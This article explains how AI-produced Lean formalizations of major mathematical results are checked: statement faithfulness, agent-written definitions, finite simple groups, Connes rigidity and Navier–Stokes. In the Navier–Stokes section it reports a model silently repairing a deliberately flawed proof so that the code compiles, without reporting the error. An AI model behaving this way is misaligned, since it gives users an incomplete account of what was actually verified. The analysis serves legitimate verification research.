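Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original propositions. A month later, Buzzard still knew of no systematic test of the release. People have published checks of individual results and small groups of results, but these checks test different things.

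The zeta result has an outside replication, to which Leech and colleagues link. It is also among the easiest cases, given its short statement.

Xie's survey covers more results in less depth. An AI system read the paper and the Lean files for each of the 38 families, and a second stage compared the theorem statements and some supporting arguments with the sources. Of the 19 main results labelled "formalized", 17 had statements that appeared faithful, including the Unique Games Conjecture, the theorem about colouring the plane and a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture on graph colouring. The survey covered only the symmetric case of the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex bodies, and did not assess whether the zeta statement was faithful. Xie did not compile any of the code, so the survey answers the first question only provisionally and does not answer the second.

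*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) examines three OpenAI constructions for multiplying whole numbers, the subject of family 109. The aim is to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n·log n steps. The constructions need roughly n·(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2⁻¹⁸², 2⁻¹⁵⁴ or 2⁻¹²⁹. The saving is far too small to notice in practice, but any positive κ beats n·log n for large enough numbers.

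The three formal statements are on Prove2Me, the platform used for Fermat's Last Theorem. Mickus and Petkevičius read them together with the definitions behind them, including the Lean definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They confirmed that the statements require the machine to produce the correct product for every length n, though the time limit may apply only from some larger n onward. They judged all three statements faithful. They also checked that the 21 entries involved had the status "Proved" and that their stored code contained no custom axioms.

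For the proofs themselves, they relied on the platform's record that the code had compiled, and they left an independent run for later. Anthropic's team did do an independent run for Fermat's Last Theorem. For the multiplication results, Buzzard's first and third questions therefore have good answers, the second has an answer that depends on Prove2Me, and the fourth has no answer.

The Turing Agent system completed Lean proofs for three results that OpenAI had published with some of the verification unfinished. These proofs verify more of the release, but they don't test the Lean code that OpenAI had already published for other results.

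A language model could compare all 290 formal statements with the papers much faster than people could, but its answers would need checking. Qiu and colleagues built a test from 197 statements in other Lean projects, 110 of which did not match their source. They left out OpenAI's repository because it has no development history to trace. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% of the statements correctly. At the same error rate, it would misclassify about 50 of the 290.

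Models also make different kinds of mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an audit called LeanTrail, in which 17.9% of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as formalized had only a weakened statement in Lean. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the results that were actually formalized. Such a cautious model could still save work, since people could concentrate on the statements it did not approve.

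For the papers without Lean code, reviewers have only the written proof to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that checks written proofs with two agents. The first breaks a proof into pieces and proposes possible errors. The second decides whether each proposed error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. In a test on research problems that deliberately used a weak model, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid proofs and at most 5% of the valid ones. A vote among 16 separate reviews by the same model caught 36% of the invalid proofs.

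With stronger models, OSVerify reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* does not identify the release that the preprints came from, but one covers the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, which is also part of family 074 in the October release. Xie found no Lean code for that family. The eleven papers were probably not typical, since all claimed progress on famous problems. Even so, the mistakes suggest that OpenAI's warning about its unformalized results, if anything, understated the risk of errors in the written proofs.

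## Finite simple groups and Connes rigidity: does the code state the theorem?

OpenAI's statement about the zeta function is easy to check because it uses Mathlib's definition. The same can be true of theorems about much more abstract objects. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) describe how Claude Code formalized Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. The theorem is that a space's cohomology groups, which measure how far local data on the space fail to fit together, are trivial above the space's dimension. The proof took about 5,000 lines of Lean, but the statement is only five lines long, and Ilin and Nugent wrote it by hand using only Mathlib's definitions.

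Checking a statement takes much longer when Mathlib lacks the definitions it uses. In Xena, Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state it.

Definitions are also what agents write worst, according to Ilin and Nugent. One of the two, an expert on Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the finished proof. The expert approved of only one of the agent's 62 new definitions, and that one probably copied a pattern Mathlib uses for a similar object. Another definition gave a new name to the condition that n is less than the dimension of X, which Mathlib can already express in a few symbols. Lean's automatic tactics may not recognize the condition under the new name. A third covered only abelian groups, although the idea applies much more widely. Agents then spent about two weeks addressing the expert's criticisms. They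 made every specific change to a theorem that the expert requested, but their definitions did not noticeably improve.

The expert was criticizing the design of these definitions and how hard they would be to reuse. None of them appears in the statement of the theorem, so even a wrong one could not have changed what Lean proved. When a theorem's statement does depend on definitions that an agent wrote, a wrong definition can change what Lean proves.

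### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which you can combine any two and undo any one, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, 16 infinite families of Lie type, and 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

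Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof had to depart from the published record at 34 noteworthy points. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they replaced a faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem with a different one. Ilin and Nugent both worked on this project.

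The statement of the theorem has to refer to every group on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones. Buzzard estimates that the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 of the more than 250,000 lines that its file imports. The definitions are in a library called Tau Ceti. According to its documentation, *TauCeti*, people set the roadmaps and can report problems, while AI systems write and review the code. By mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

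Such a check would take expertise. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and Robert Griess first constructed it in 1980 using a 196,884-dimensional algebra. A reader could easily overlook a wrong sign in a definition like that.

### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard considers the proof itself to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This sounds circular, but it makes sense for a theorem that a list is complete. Here is a small example:

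```
import Mathlib

def smallPrimes : List ℕ := [2, 3, 5, 7, 9]

def Complete : Prop :=
  ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p < 10 → p ∈ smallPrimes
```

`Complete` states that every prime below 10 is in the list. This is true, and a proof only has to check the numbers from 0 to 9. If the author had left out 5, the statement would be false and Lean would accept no proof of it. A proof of `Complete` is therefore good evidence that nothing is missing. But the list also contains 9, which is not prime, and Lean still accepts the proof.

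The classification has the same form. The Monster is a finite simple group outside the infinite families, so if a mistake in its definition produced some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the formal theorem would be false. The same goes for the other 25 sporadic groups. If the code has 26 sporadic entries and each defines a single group, every entry must be a real sporadic group, because the 26 entries have to cover all 26. At worst, two names could be swapped, which would not affect the theorem.

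The inference fails when a mistake makes the statement easier to prove. Suppose one entry on the list described a property instead of a single group, and an error let any group with an element of order 2 (a transformation that undoes itself when repeated) satisfy it. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite simple group is either cyclic or has an even number of elements, and any group with an even number of elements contains an element of order 2. The formal "classification" would then follow from their result, the odd-order theorem, which mathematicians checked in Coq years ago. The statement would be true even if the definitions of the Monster and all the other sporadic groups were wrong.

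The infinite families therefore need more attention than the sporadic groups. Counting entries doesn't help with a family, and a family defined too broadly could include a sporadic group by accident. An error in the hypotheses could also weaken the theorem. For example, if the code defined "simple" too strictly, the theorem would cover fewer groups than it should. A statement that uses Mathlib's definitions of finite and simple groups avoids this problem.

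The length of the proof offers only limited reassurance that no entry on the list is defined too loosely. Exploiting a loose definition would not take 43 million lines, but agents that followed the literature would have written most of those lines even if a definition was too loose. The loose definition would only have made it easier for them to show that an unknown group matches an entry on the list.

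### Connes's rigidity conjecture

A disproof by counterexample is less reassuring in this way, because looser definitions make counterexamples easier to find. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, including a disproof of a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. The Lean code for the Connes disproof has about 37,000 lines.

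The conjecture concerns the group von Neumann algebra, L(G). Each element of a group G acts on functions on G by shifting them, and L(G) consists of all combinations of these shifts, together with certain limits. Different groups can have the same algebra. One example is the numbers 0 to 3, added as remainders after division by 4, and the pairs of binary digits 00, 01, 10 and 11, added without carrying. These groups are different because 1 + 1 is 2 in the first, while every element of the second gives 00 when added to itself. But both algebras amount to lists of four complex numbers, added and multiplied entry by entry. Connes conjectured that if a group has two particular properties, no different group has the same algebra.

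The first property is having infinite conjugacy classes (ICC). This means that for every element g other than the identity, hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h ranges over the group. A non-identity element g that commutes with everything violates this condition, because hgh⁻¹ is then always g.

The second, Kazhdan's property (T), is about how a group can act on a space by linear transformations that preserve lengths, such as rotations. If a group has property (T), any such action with vectors that hardly move must also have a nonzero vector that doesn't move at all. The integers lack this property. For example, they can act on an infinite sequence of planes, with the number 1 rotating the first by 1 degree, the second by half a degree, the third by a quarter, and so on. Vectors in the later planes hardly move, but only the zero vector stays fixed.

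OpenAI's counterexample uses, on a much larger scale, the difference between adding with and without carrying. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* that each of the two basic groups combines a commutative group D with a group H that acts on it. H is the same in both. In the first group, every element of D gives zero when added to itself, but in the second, D also contains elements of order 4. H has no elements of finite order apart from the identity, so only the second group has elements of order 4, and the two groups are therefore different. Their algebras, however, depend only on a space of points derived from D, a measure of volume in that space, and how H moves the points. OpenAI's model found a way to match the two spaces that preserves the volume and the movements but not the rule for adding points.

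Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, adds that OpenAI's construction gives infinitely many different groups with the same algebra. This also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many groups with the two properties can share an algebra.

### Nielsen's objection

J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas responded the next day with a paper arguing that the disproof is invalid. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, Nielsen followed the construction through the 37,000 lines and concluded that one of the two groups is not ICC and does not have property (T). Nielsen suggested three possible explanations:

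- the code's version of property (T) differs from Kazhdan's;
- the code proves the properties for only part of the group;
- the group in the code is not the one that OpenAI describes.

On the first property, Nielsen argued that the lemmas in the code are about objects derived from the group and don't directly cover certain elements of the group itself. But Nielsen also wrote that whether the lemmas apply to every element depends on how two parts of the construction fit together. The argument therefore identifies a possible error but doesn't show that there is one.

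The paper's abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, concludes that "The conjecture remains open." It adds that Nielsen formalized the objections in Lean, with no errors and no `sorry`. That would mean one Lean proof shows that a group has a property and another shows that it doesn't. Unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, the two proofs must use different definitions, so compiling Nielsen's code doesn't settle which side is right. It would be more informative to take the group directly from OpenAI's file, write Kazhdan's definition afresh, and try to prove in Lean that the group fails it.

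The conjecture is false regardless of what OpenAI's code contains. Zhou found another counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary proof by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. In Zhou's version, D and H stay the same and only how H acts on D changes. Zhou used Lean for selected parts of the argument and personally checked the whole paper. Two specialists, Cyril Houdayer and Yehuda Shalom, commented on it. Zhou also compares the two constructions and describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties.

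A third counterexample is in a manuscript on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. The first of its two groups consists of pairs (v, g), where v is a vector of four integers and g is a matrix from a group called Sp₄(ℤ). The proof that this group is ICC has to check pairs of the form (v, −I), because −I commutes with every matrix in Sp₄(ℤ). Conjugating such a pair by a shift m gives (v + 2m, −I), and there are infinitely many choices of m, so the pair has infinitely many conjugates. The first group was already a standard example of property (T), and the second has the property because the two share a subgroup that makes up a finite fraction of each.

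The manuscript also cites a theorem of Connes and Vaughan Jones that if an ICC group with property (T) has the same algebra as a second group, the second group is also ICC and has property (T). So if Nielsen were right about one of OpenAI's groups, either the other group would also lack at least one of these properties or the two groups would have different algebras. Nielsen had not checked whether the other group is ICC.

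Specialists don't seem to have published a direct reply to Nielsen. Still, the claim that the conjecture remains open is wrong, and nothing in the reported argument gives a good reason to doubt OpenAI's groups. But the counterexamples in Zhou's paper and the Anthropic manuscript cannot show that OpenAI's code defines property (T) correctly. This matters most for the infinite family of groups, because the main theorems in those two papers each cover only one pair.

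But Nielsen's general warning about misleading definitions is sound. As evidence that such mistakes happen, 梦晨 mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms, all in code that Lean had accepted. 梦晨 doesn't name the benchmarks or the auditors, or say how many statements they examined, so readers can't trace the figure or turn it into an error rate. The expert review of PAPER2LEAN's output is more informative because the reviewers also counted the faithful statements.

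### The smooth Poincaré conjecture

Even a formal statement that matches a famous conjecture exactly may cover only part of the papers published with it. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched one to one in a way that is continuous in both directions, and they are smoothly equivalent if some such matching also has derivatives in both directions.

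GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth equivalence with the function y = x³. This function matches the real line with itself continuously, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at 0. The line is still smoothly equivalent to itself, because y = x is smooth in both directions. To refute the conjecture, OpenAI's model had to find a space that has no such smooth matching with the ordinary sphere.

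The Lean theorem is the negation of the conjecture, so a single such "exotic" sphere is enough. A public build report records that Lean accepted the proof with only the standard axioms. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, and they determine the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant. OpenAI's release note excludes both results from the Lean theorem, so for now they depend on the written proofs. Unlike the code for Lech's conjecture, this code includes the most famous result and omits the other two.

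The Lean proof also uses a different method from the lead paper. The paper uses Khovanov homology to distinguish its exotic spheres from the ordinary one, while the Lean proof does so for one construction by counting nonabelian monopoles. The Lean proof confirms that the conjecture is false, but it does not confirm the lead paper's argument.

### Testing a definition

Reading a definition is not the only way to check it. A person or an agent can also prove things about it in Lean.

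The simplest test, which Theo's agents also use, is a sanity lemma: an easy fact that must hold if the definition is right. For the list of small primes, an obvious choice is that every number on it is prime:

```
def AllPrime : Prop :=
  ∀ p ∈ smallPrimes, p.Prime
```

This is false because of the 9, so trying to prove it would expose the mistake that `Complete` missed. The corresponding test for the classification is to prove that every group on the list is finite and simple. But a sanity lemma detects only errors that affect the fact it states. The list 2, 3, 5 would pass the lemma about primes despite lacking 7. An agent that has misunderstood a concept may also choose lemmas that fit the misunderstanding.

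Mathematicians can test a definition on examples where they already know the answer. Some of these should be examples that don't fit, because a definition so loose that every group satisfied it would pass any test that used only positive examples. A definition of property (T), for instance, should include Sp₄(ℤ) and exclude the integers.

A natural way to check the definition of a particular finite group is to count its elements. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, not yet including the Monster, and eight of the 18 infinite families. He proves in Lean that the groups are simple and how many elements each has. Size alone does not always identify a group, because two of the families, one orthogonal and one symplectic, contain different groups of equal size. Höhn tells these apart by counting the conjugacy classes of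 elements of order 2.

One can also prove that a new definition is equivalent to another standard one. For example, *The Baum-Connes conjecture* (2026) characterizes property (T) without mentioning vectors that hardly move. A group has the property exactly when an algebra built from the group contains an element that acts in every unitary representation (the length-preserving actions described above) as the projection onto the fixed vectors. A Lean proof that the two descriptions agree would rule out a slip in either one alone, but not an error in something they share, such as the definition of a unitary representation. The equivalence can also be very hard to prove, as with the two meanings of "modular" in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

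An independent restatement goes further. Someone who has not seen the code writes the whole formal statement from the literature, and then a person or an agent tries to prove the two versions equivalent. For the classification, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives an early human-written Lean statement of the theorem, with the proof deliberately omitted. The statement defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of generators and the equations they satisfy.

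Presentations are short, but a small mistake in one can define a different group. The equations r³ = 1, s² = 1 and (rs)² = 1 describe the six symmetries of a triangle. If someone types r² instead of r³, the code still compiles, but the group has four elements. In a Lean community discussion that Carneiro (2024) joined, another participant expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define by presentations, but thought it would be much harder to prove anything about the definitions. Showing that van Doorn's groups are the same as those in Tau Ceti would require such a proof. Even then, both definitions could be wrong if their authors had copied the same misprint from a published table.

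Comparing code with the literature is easier if a reader can find the right passage. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a later project that linked every Lean declaration to a permanent tag in its source text, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. The reader still has to judge whether the declaration matches the tagged passage.

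## Navier–Stokes: a checked theorem and a different written proof

The Lean proof that exotic spheres exist uses a visibly different method from the lead paper. But when two proofs of a theorem differ only in the details, readers may assume that Lean has checked both. Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

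### What Lean checked

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid with viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out its motion. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep doing so. The official description lists four alternatives. In A and B, the motion always stays smooth. In C and D, it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, either in infinite space (C) or in a flow that repeats periodically in every direction (D).

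According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of statements C and D 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version, which is in the public repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*. The Lean theorem for C is that, for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting velocity and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time.

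The written proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is more than 160 pages long. It constructs a flow that starts at rest. The flow's speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. Any other smooth solution with the same force and bounded energy must match this flow until time 1, so no such solution can continue beyond that time.

The theorem does not cover a fluid with no outside force, the case most experts had been working on. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a specially designed force.

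The formal statement also has to match the official problem. In January, a participant in the Lean community's chat thought that an earlier, mostly AI-generated formal statement was wrong. Bastounis and colleagues do not raise this objection to OpenAI's version, and they accept that Lean has settled the theorem. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. That confidence is justified for the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues argue that it should not extend to the paper.

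### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

The first example is simple enough to check by hand. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1.

They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, in which they treat −1 as a double root of p and 1 as a single root, conclude that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0, p(x) is 1 but (x − 1)(x + 1)² is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative when x < 1. The double root is actually 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is at least 0 when x ≥ −1, so the theorem is true.

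Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct Lean proof that used the right multiplicities. Such a proof can look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
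  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line contains the correct factorization, which the tactic `ring` confirms by multiplying out. The last line combines the facts that (x − 1)² and x + 1 are both nonnegative. Someone who sees only this code can't tell that the written proof used a different factorization.

If the model had kept the factorization from the written proof, `ring` would have failed. The model could also have had Lean confirm the mistake:

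```
theorem wrong_factor : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ,
    x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

This proof substitutes 0 for x and gets 1 = −1. So the model could have reported the error, but the user had asked for code that compiles, and the model could only provide it by repairing the argument. If the user learns only that Lean accepted the proof, they won't know about the repair.

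A model can also replace a written proof that is already correct. In another example, the theorem says that if A is a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns trade places, then the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that the eigenvalues of A are on its diagonal and every other entry is 0. The trace of A² is then the sum of the squared eigenvalues. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and added up the squares of all the original entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first method gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the second gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Lean checked only the model's proof, although the written one is also correct.

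Bastounis and colleagues trace both outcomes to the test for success, which checks only whether Lean accepts a proof of the formal statement. If the written proof is wrong, the agent has to depart from it to succeed. Agents such as Theo's do report errors, but their instructions require them to follow the paper.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues then compared two passages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code. They make no claim that the paper is wrong.

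Lemma 8.6 is about functions on a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given such a function F with average 0, there is a function φ whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. The lemma also limits how large φ and its derivatives can be.

The proof splits F into waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂) other than (0, 0). To find φ, it divides each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, apart from a constant factor. This number is never 0, but it can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, and dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times as large. In general, the division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times |k|, the length of k.

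The smoothness of F makes up for this loss. Each additional derivative of F with a known bound makes the waves shrink by one more power of |k|. To bound the first m derivatives of φ, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F. Taking m derivatives and dividing use up m + 1 of the m + 4 powers, so the remaining terms shrink like 1/|k|³. Their sum over all pairs k is finite, but the sum of 1/|k|² would be infinite.

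The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 derivatives of F instead. The terms in its sum shrink like 1/|k|⁴, and the sum is also finite. The bound proved in Lean is weaker than the paper's because it requires an extra derivative of F. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in related parts of the code.

The difference doesn't affect the Navier–Stokes theorem. OpenAI applies the lemma to smooth functions, and the paper has bounds for their derivatives of every order, so a proof that loses five derivatives instead of four only has to use the bound for the next order. The paper's sharper version appears to be correct, since the calculation above is standard, but Lean didn't check it.

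### The pressure at the edge of a ball

The other mismatch is in the proof that any competing solution agrees with OpenAI's flow until time 1. Let w be the difference between the two velocities, which the proof has to show is 0. It shows that the energy of w inside a ball of radius R is at most a constant divided by R. As R grows, the bound shrinks to 0, so w must be 0 everywhere.

The difficult part is that pressure can carry energy across the edge of the ball. Inequality (10.19) in the paper limits this contribution. Let A measure how steeply w varies inside the ball, let B measure how large w is there, and let C be a constant that doesn't depend on R. The two limits are:

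| Version | Limit on the pressure's contribution |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)] |

The last terms agree after multiplying out the brackets. But the Lean version contains A and the paper's does not, and neither limit follows directly from the other. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time before the end of the interval, while the paper's holds only at almost every time.

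The proofs also differ. Both use operators called Riesz transforms to reconstruct the pressure from the velocities. The paper applies these to products of velocities and cites a standard theorem to bound the result. The Lean proof moves the transforms to another factor in the integral, where it needs only a simpler version of that theorem, which follows easily from Fourier analysis. This approach involves a derivative of w, which is why A appears.

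Either limit is enough for the conclusion. Viscosity removes energy from w at the rate A², and this loss can absorb any contribution that grows more slowly than A². Since B is at most a constant times A + 1/R, the fastest-growing terms in the two limits, B · B^(1/2) in the paper and A · B^(1/2) in the Lean version, both grow at most like A^(3/2). What remains is at most a constant divided by R.

Once the proof has shown that w is 0, B is also 0, and so are both sides of the paper's inequality (10.19). Any proof of uniqueness therefore implies (10.19). The paper can't rely on this, because its own proof of uniqueness depends on (10.19). The Lean proof doesn't establish whether the paper's reasons for the inequality are sound.

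The Navier–Stokes theorem would hold even if both of the paper's bounds were false, because the Lean proof uses its own versions of those bounds, which Lean has checked.

### How much a Lean proof supports the paper

Two mismatches show that the Lean code is not a step-by-step translation. Bastounis and colleagues expect more, including in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations (the version without viscosity), where they have made only preliminary checks. OpenAI describes the repository as a formalization of the papers' "results", which is compatible with using different arguments. A reader who took the code as a check of every line in the paper would be misreading that description.

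Bastounis and colleagues write that this kind of verification "may offer no confidence" in a written argument. A developer of Aristotle expressed an opposing view on Hacker News in January, before their paper appeared. The developer wrote that if the system manages to translate an English proof into Lean, this is "a strong vote of confidence" in that proof.

Which view is more accurate depends on whether the agent could have completed the Lean proof without a sound written proof. Suppose an agent completes a Lean proof for 90% of the sound written proofs it receives and 10% of the flawed ones. Its success then multiplies by nine the odds that a written proof is sound. If a stronger agent succeeds with 90% of the sound proofs and 80% of the flawed ones, because it can repair or replace the flawed ones, its success multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. The polynomial example resembles the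 second case, since any good model can prove the theorem on its own.

The Navier–Stokes proof is probably closer to the first. OpenAI says the model that found the argument was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which formalized it in 17 hours. GPT-6 Astra would be unlikely to succeed if the overall plan were unsound. But it could easily have repaired or replaced individual estimates, so the Lean proof is much better evidence for the paper's plan than for any particular inequality.

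### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for all programs.

Their argument relies on definitions that may not define anything. Suppose a textbook has an equation in natural numbers that also contains a parameter n. The author calls the smallest n for which the equation has no solution N, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is 2x = n, then N is 1 and r is 1/2. But if it is x + y = n, every n has a solution, namely x = n and y = 0. Then N and r don't exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. An agent that only wants Lean's approval could instead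 write:

```
import Mathlib

noncomputable def firstUnsolvable : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / ((firstUnsolvable : ℚ) + 1)

theorem square_of_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

Lean accepts this. `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers or, by convention, 0 if the set is empty. Here the set is empty, so r becomes 1, a value it never has in the textbook.

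To avoid such mistakes for every possible equation, a translator would have to decide whether some n has no solution. With an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, the translator could check one n at a time by finding out whether a program that tries all possible solutions for that n ever stops. But the translator would still have to check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if every n has a solution, this search never ends.

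Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works for polynomial equations with nine or more unknowns, even with the imaginary device. They use a theorem by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich that any program can be turned into a polynomial equation that has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. To decide whether N exists, the translator would therefore have to decide whether some input makes the program run forever, which is known to be harder than the halting problem. More complicated definitions raise the difficulty without limit, which is what Bastounis and colleagues mean when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

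The theorem applies only to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with the verdict that none exists, and must never be wrong. It does not cover a system that may also answer "I can't tell". Bastounis and colleagues write that a translator will often have to give that answer, and they plan further papers on trustworthy systems.

A translator can also turn the author's hidden assumption into an explicit hypothesis:

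```
theorem square_if_exists (N : ℕ) (r : ℚ)
    (hN : IsLeast {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n} N)
    (hr : r = 1 / ((N : ℚ) + 1)) :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The hypothesis `hN` requires N to be the smallest number without a solution. Anyone who uses the theorem must first prove this, which is impossible for x + y = n. A reader can fairly object that the textbook, unlike this version, took N's existence for granted. But the translator can report that difference as a gap, much as a human referee would ask the author why N exists, and neither has to solve the problem for all equations to do so.

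The theorem also implies little about any single paper. It rules out a single method that works for every equation, but a person or an agent may well find the answer for a particular equation, as with x + y = n. Likewise, engineers regularly prove that particular programs stop. No algorithm can decide which mathematical statements are provable, yet agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In most papers the translator's task is even easier, because an author who introduces an object normally proves that it exists, and the translator only has to translate that proof.

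Computability does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either. Neither Lemma 8.6 nor inequality (10.19) is ambiguous in the way r is. The Lean proof could use different estimates from the written proof because the test was whether Lean accepted the final theorem.

Reports of how often agents mistranslate in practice vary widely, and a worst-case theorem does not predict these rates. Bastounis and colleagues describe a library in which Meta reported translating 26 textbooks. A Lean user who examined one of the books found a fatal error in every statement that Meta counted as formalized, although other AI systems had checked the translations. By contrast, the experts who reviewed PAPER2LEAN's output judged about 96% of the items faithful.

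### When the written proof still matters

Someone who only wants to know whether alternative C is true can rely on the Lean theorem and ignore the paper, but mathematicians who want to use parts of the paper can't rely on Lean alone. For example, a researcher might want to apply Lemma 8.6 to a function with bounds on only four derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so the researcher would have to check the paper's proof.

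The paper also gives rates for the breakdown that the final Lean theorem leaves out. With a time τ remaining before the breakdown, the radius of the flow's core shrinks in proportion to √τ, and its top speed grows slightly faster than 1/√τ. The formal statement is only that a smooth solution with bounded energy can't exist for all time. Anyone who relies on the rates needs either the written proof or a separate Lean theorem about them.

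People who want to extend a method depend even more on a correct explanation. If a paper contains a mistake that an agent repaired only in the Lean code, readers may spend months trying to generalize a step that fails. Bastounis and colleagues add that faulty written proofs could harm future AI models trained on them. They recommend that papers with Lean proofs go through the same peer review as other papers.

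One possible remedy is to have a model write a new paper from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check that the new text matches both the code and the original argument. Comparing it with the original argument is necessary only to find out whether the original was right. Readers who just want a correct explanation need only check the new text against the code.

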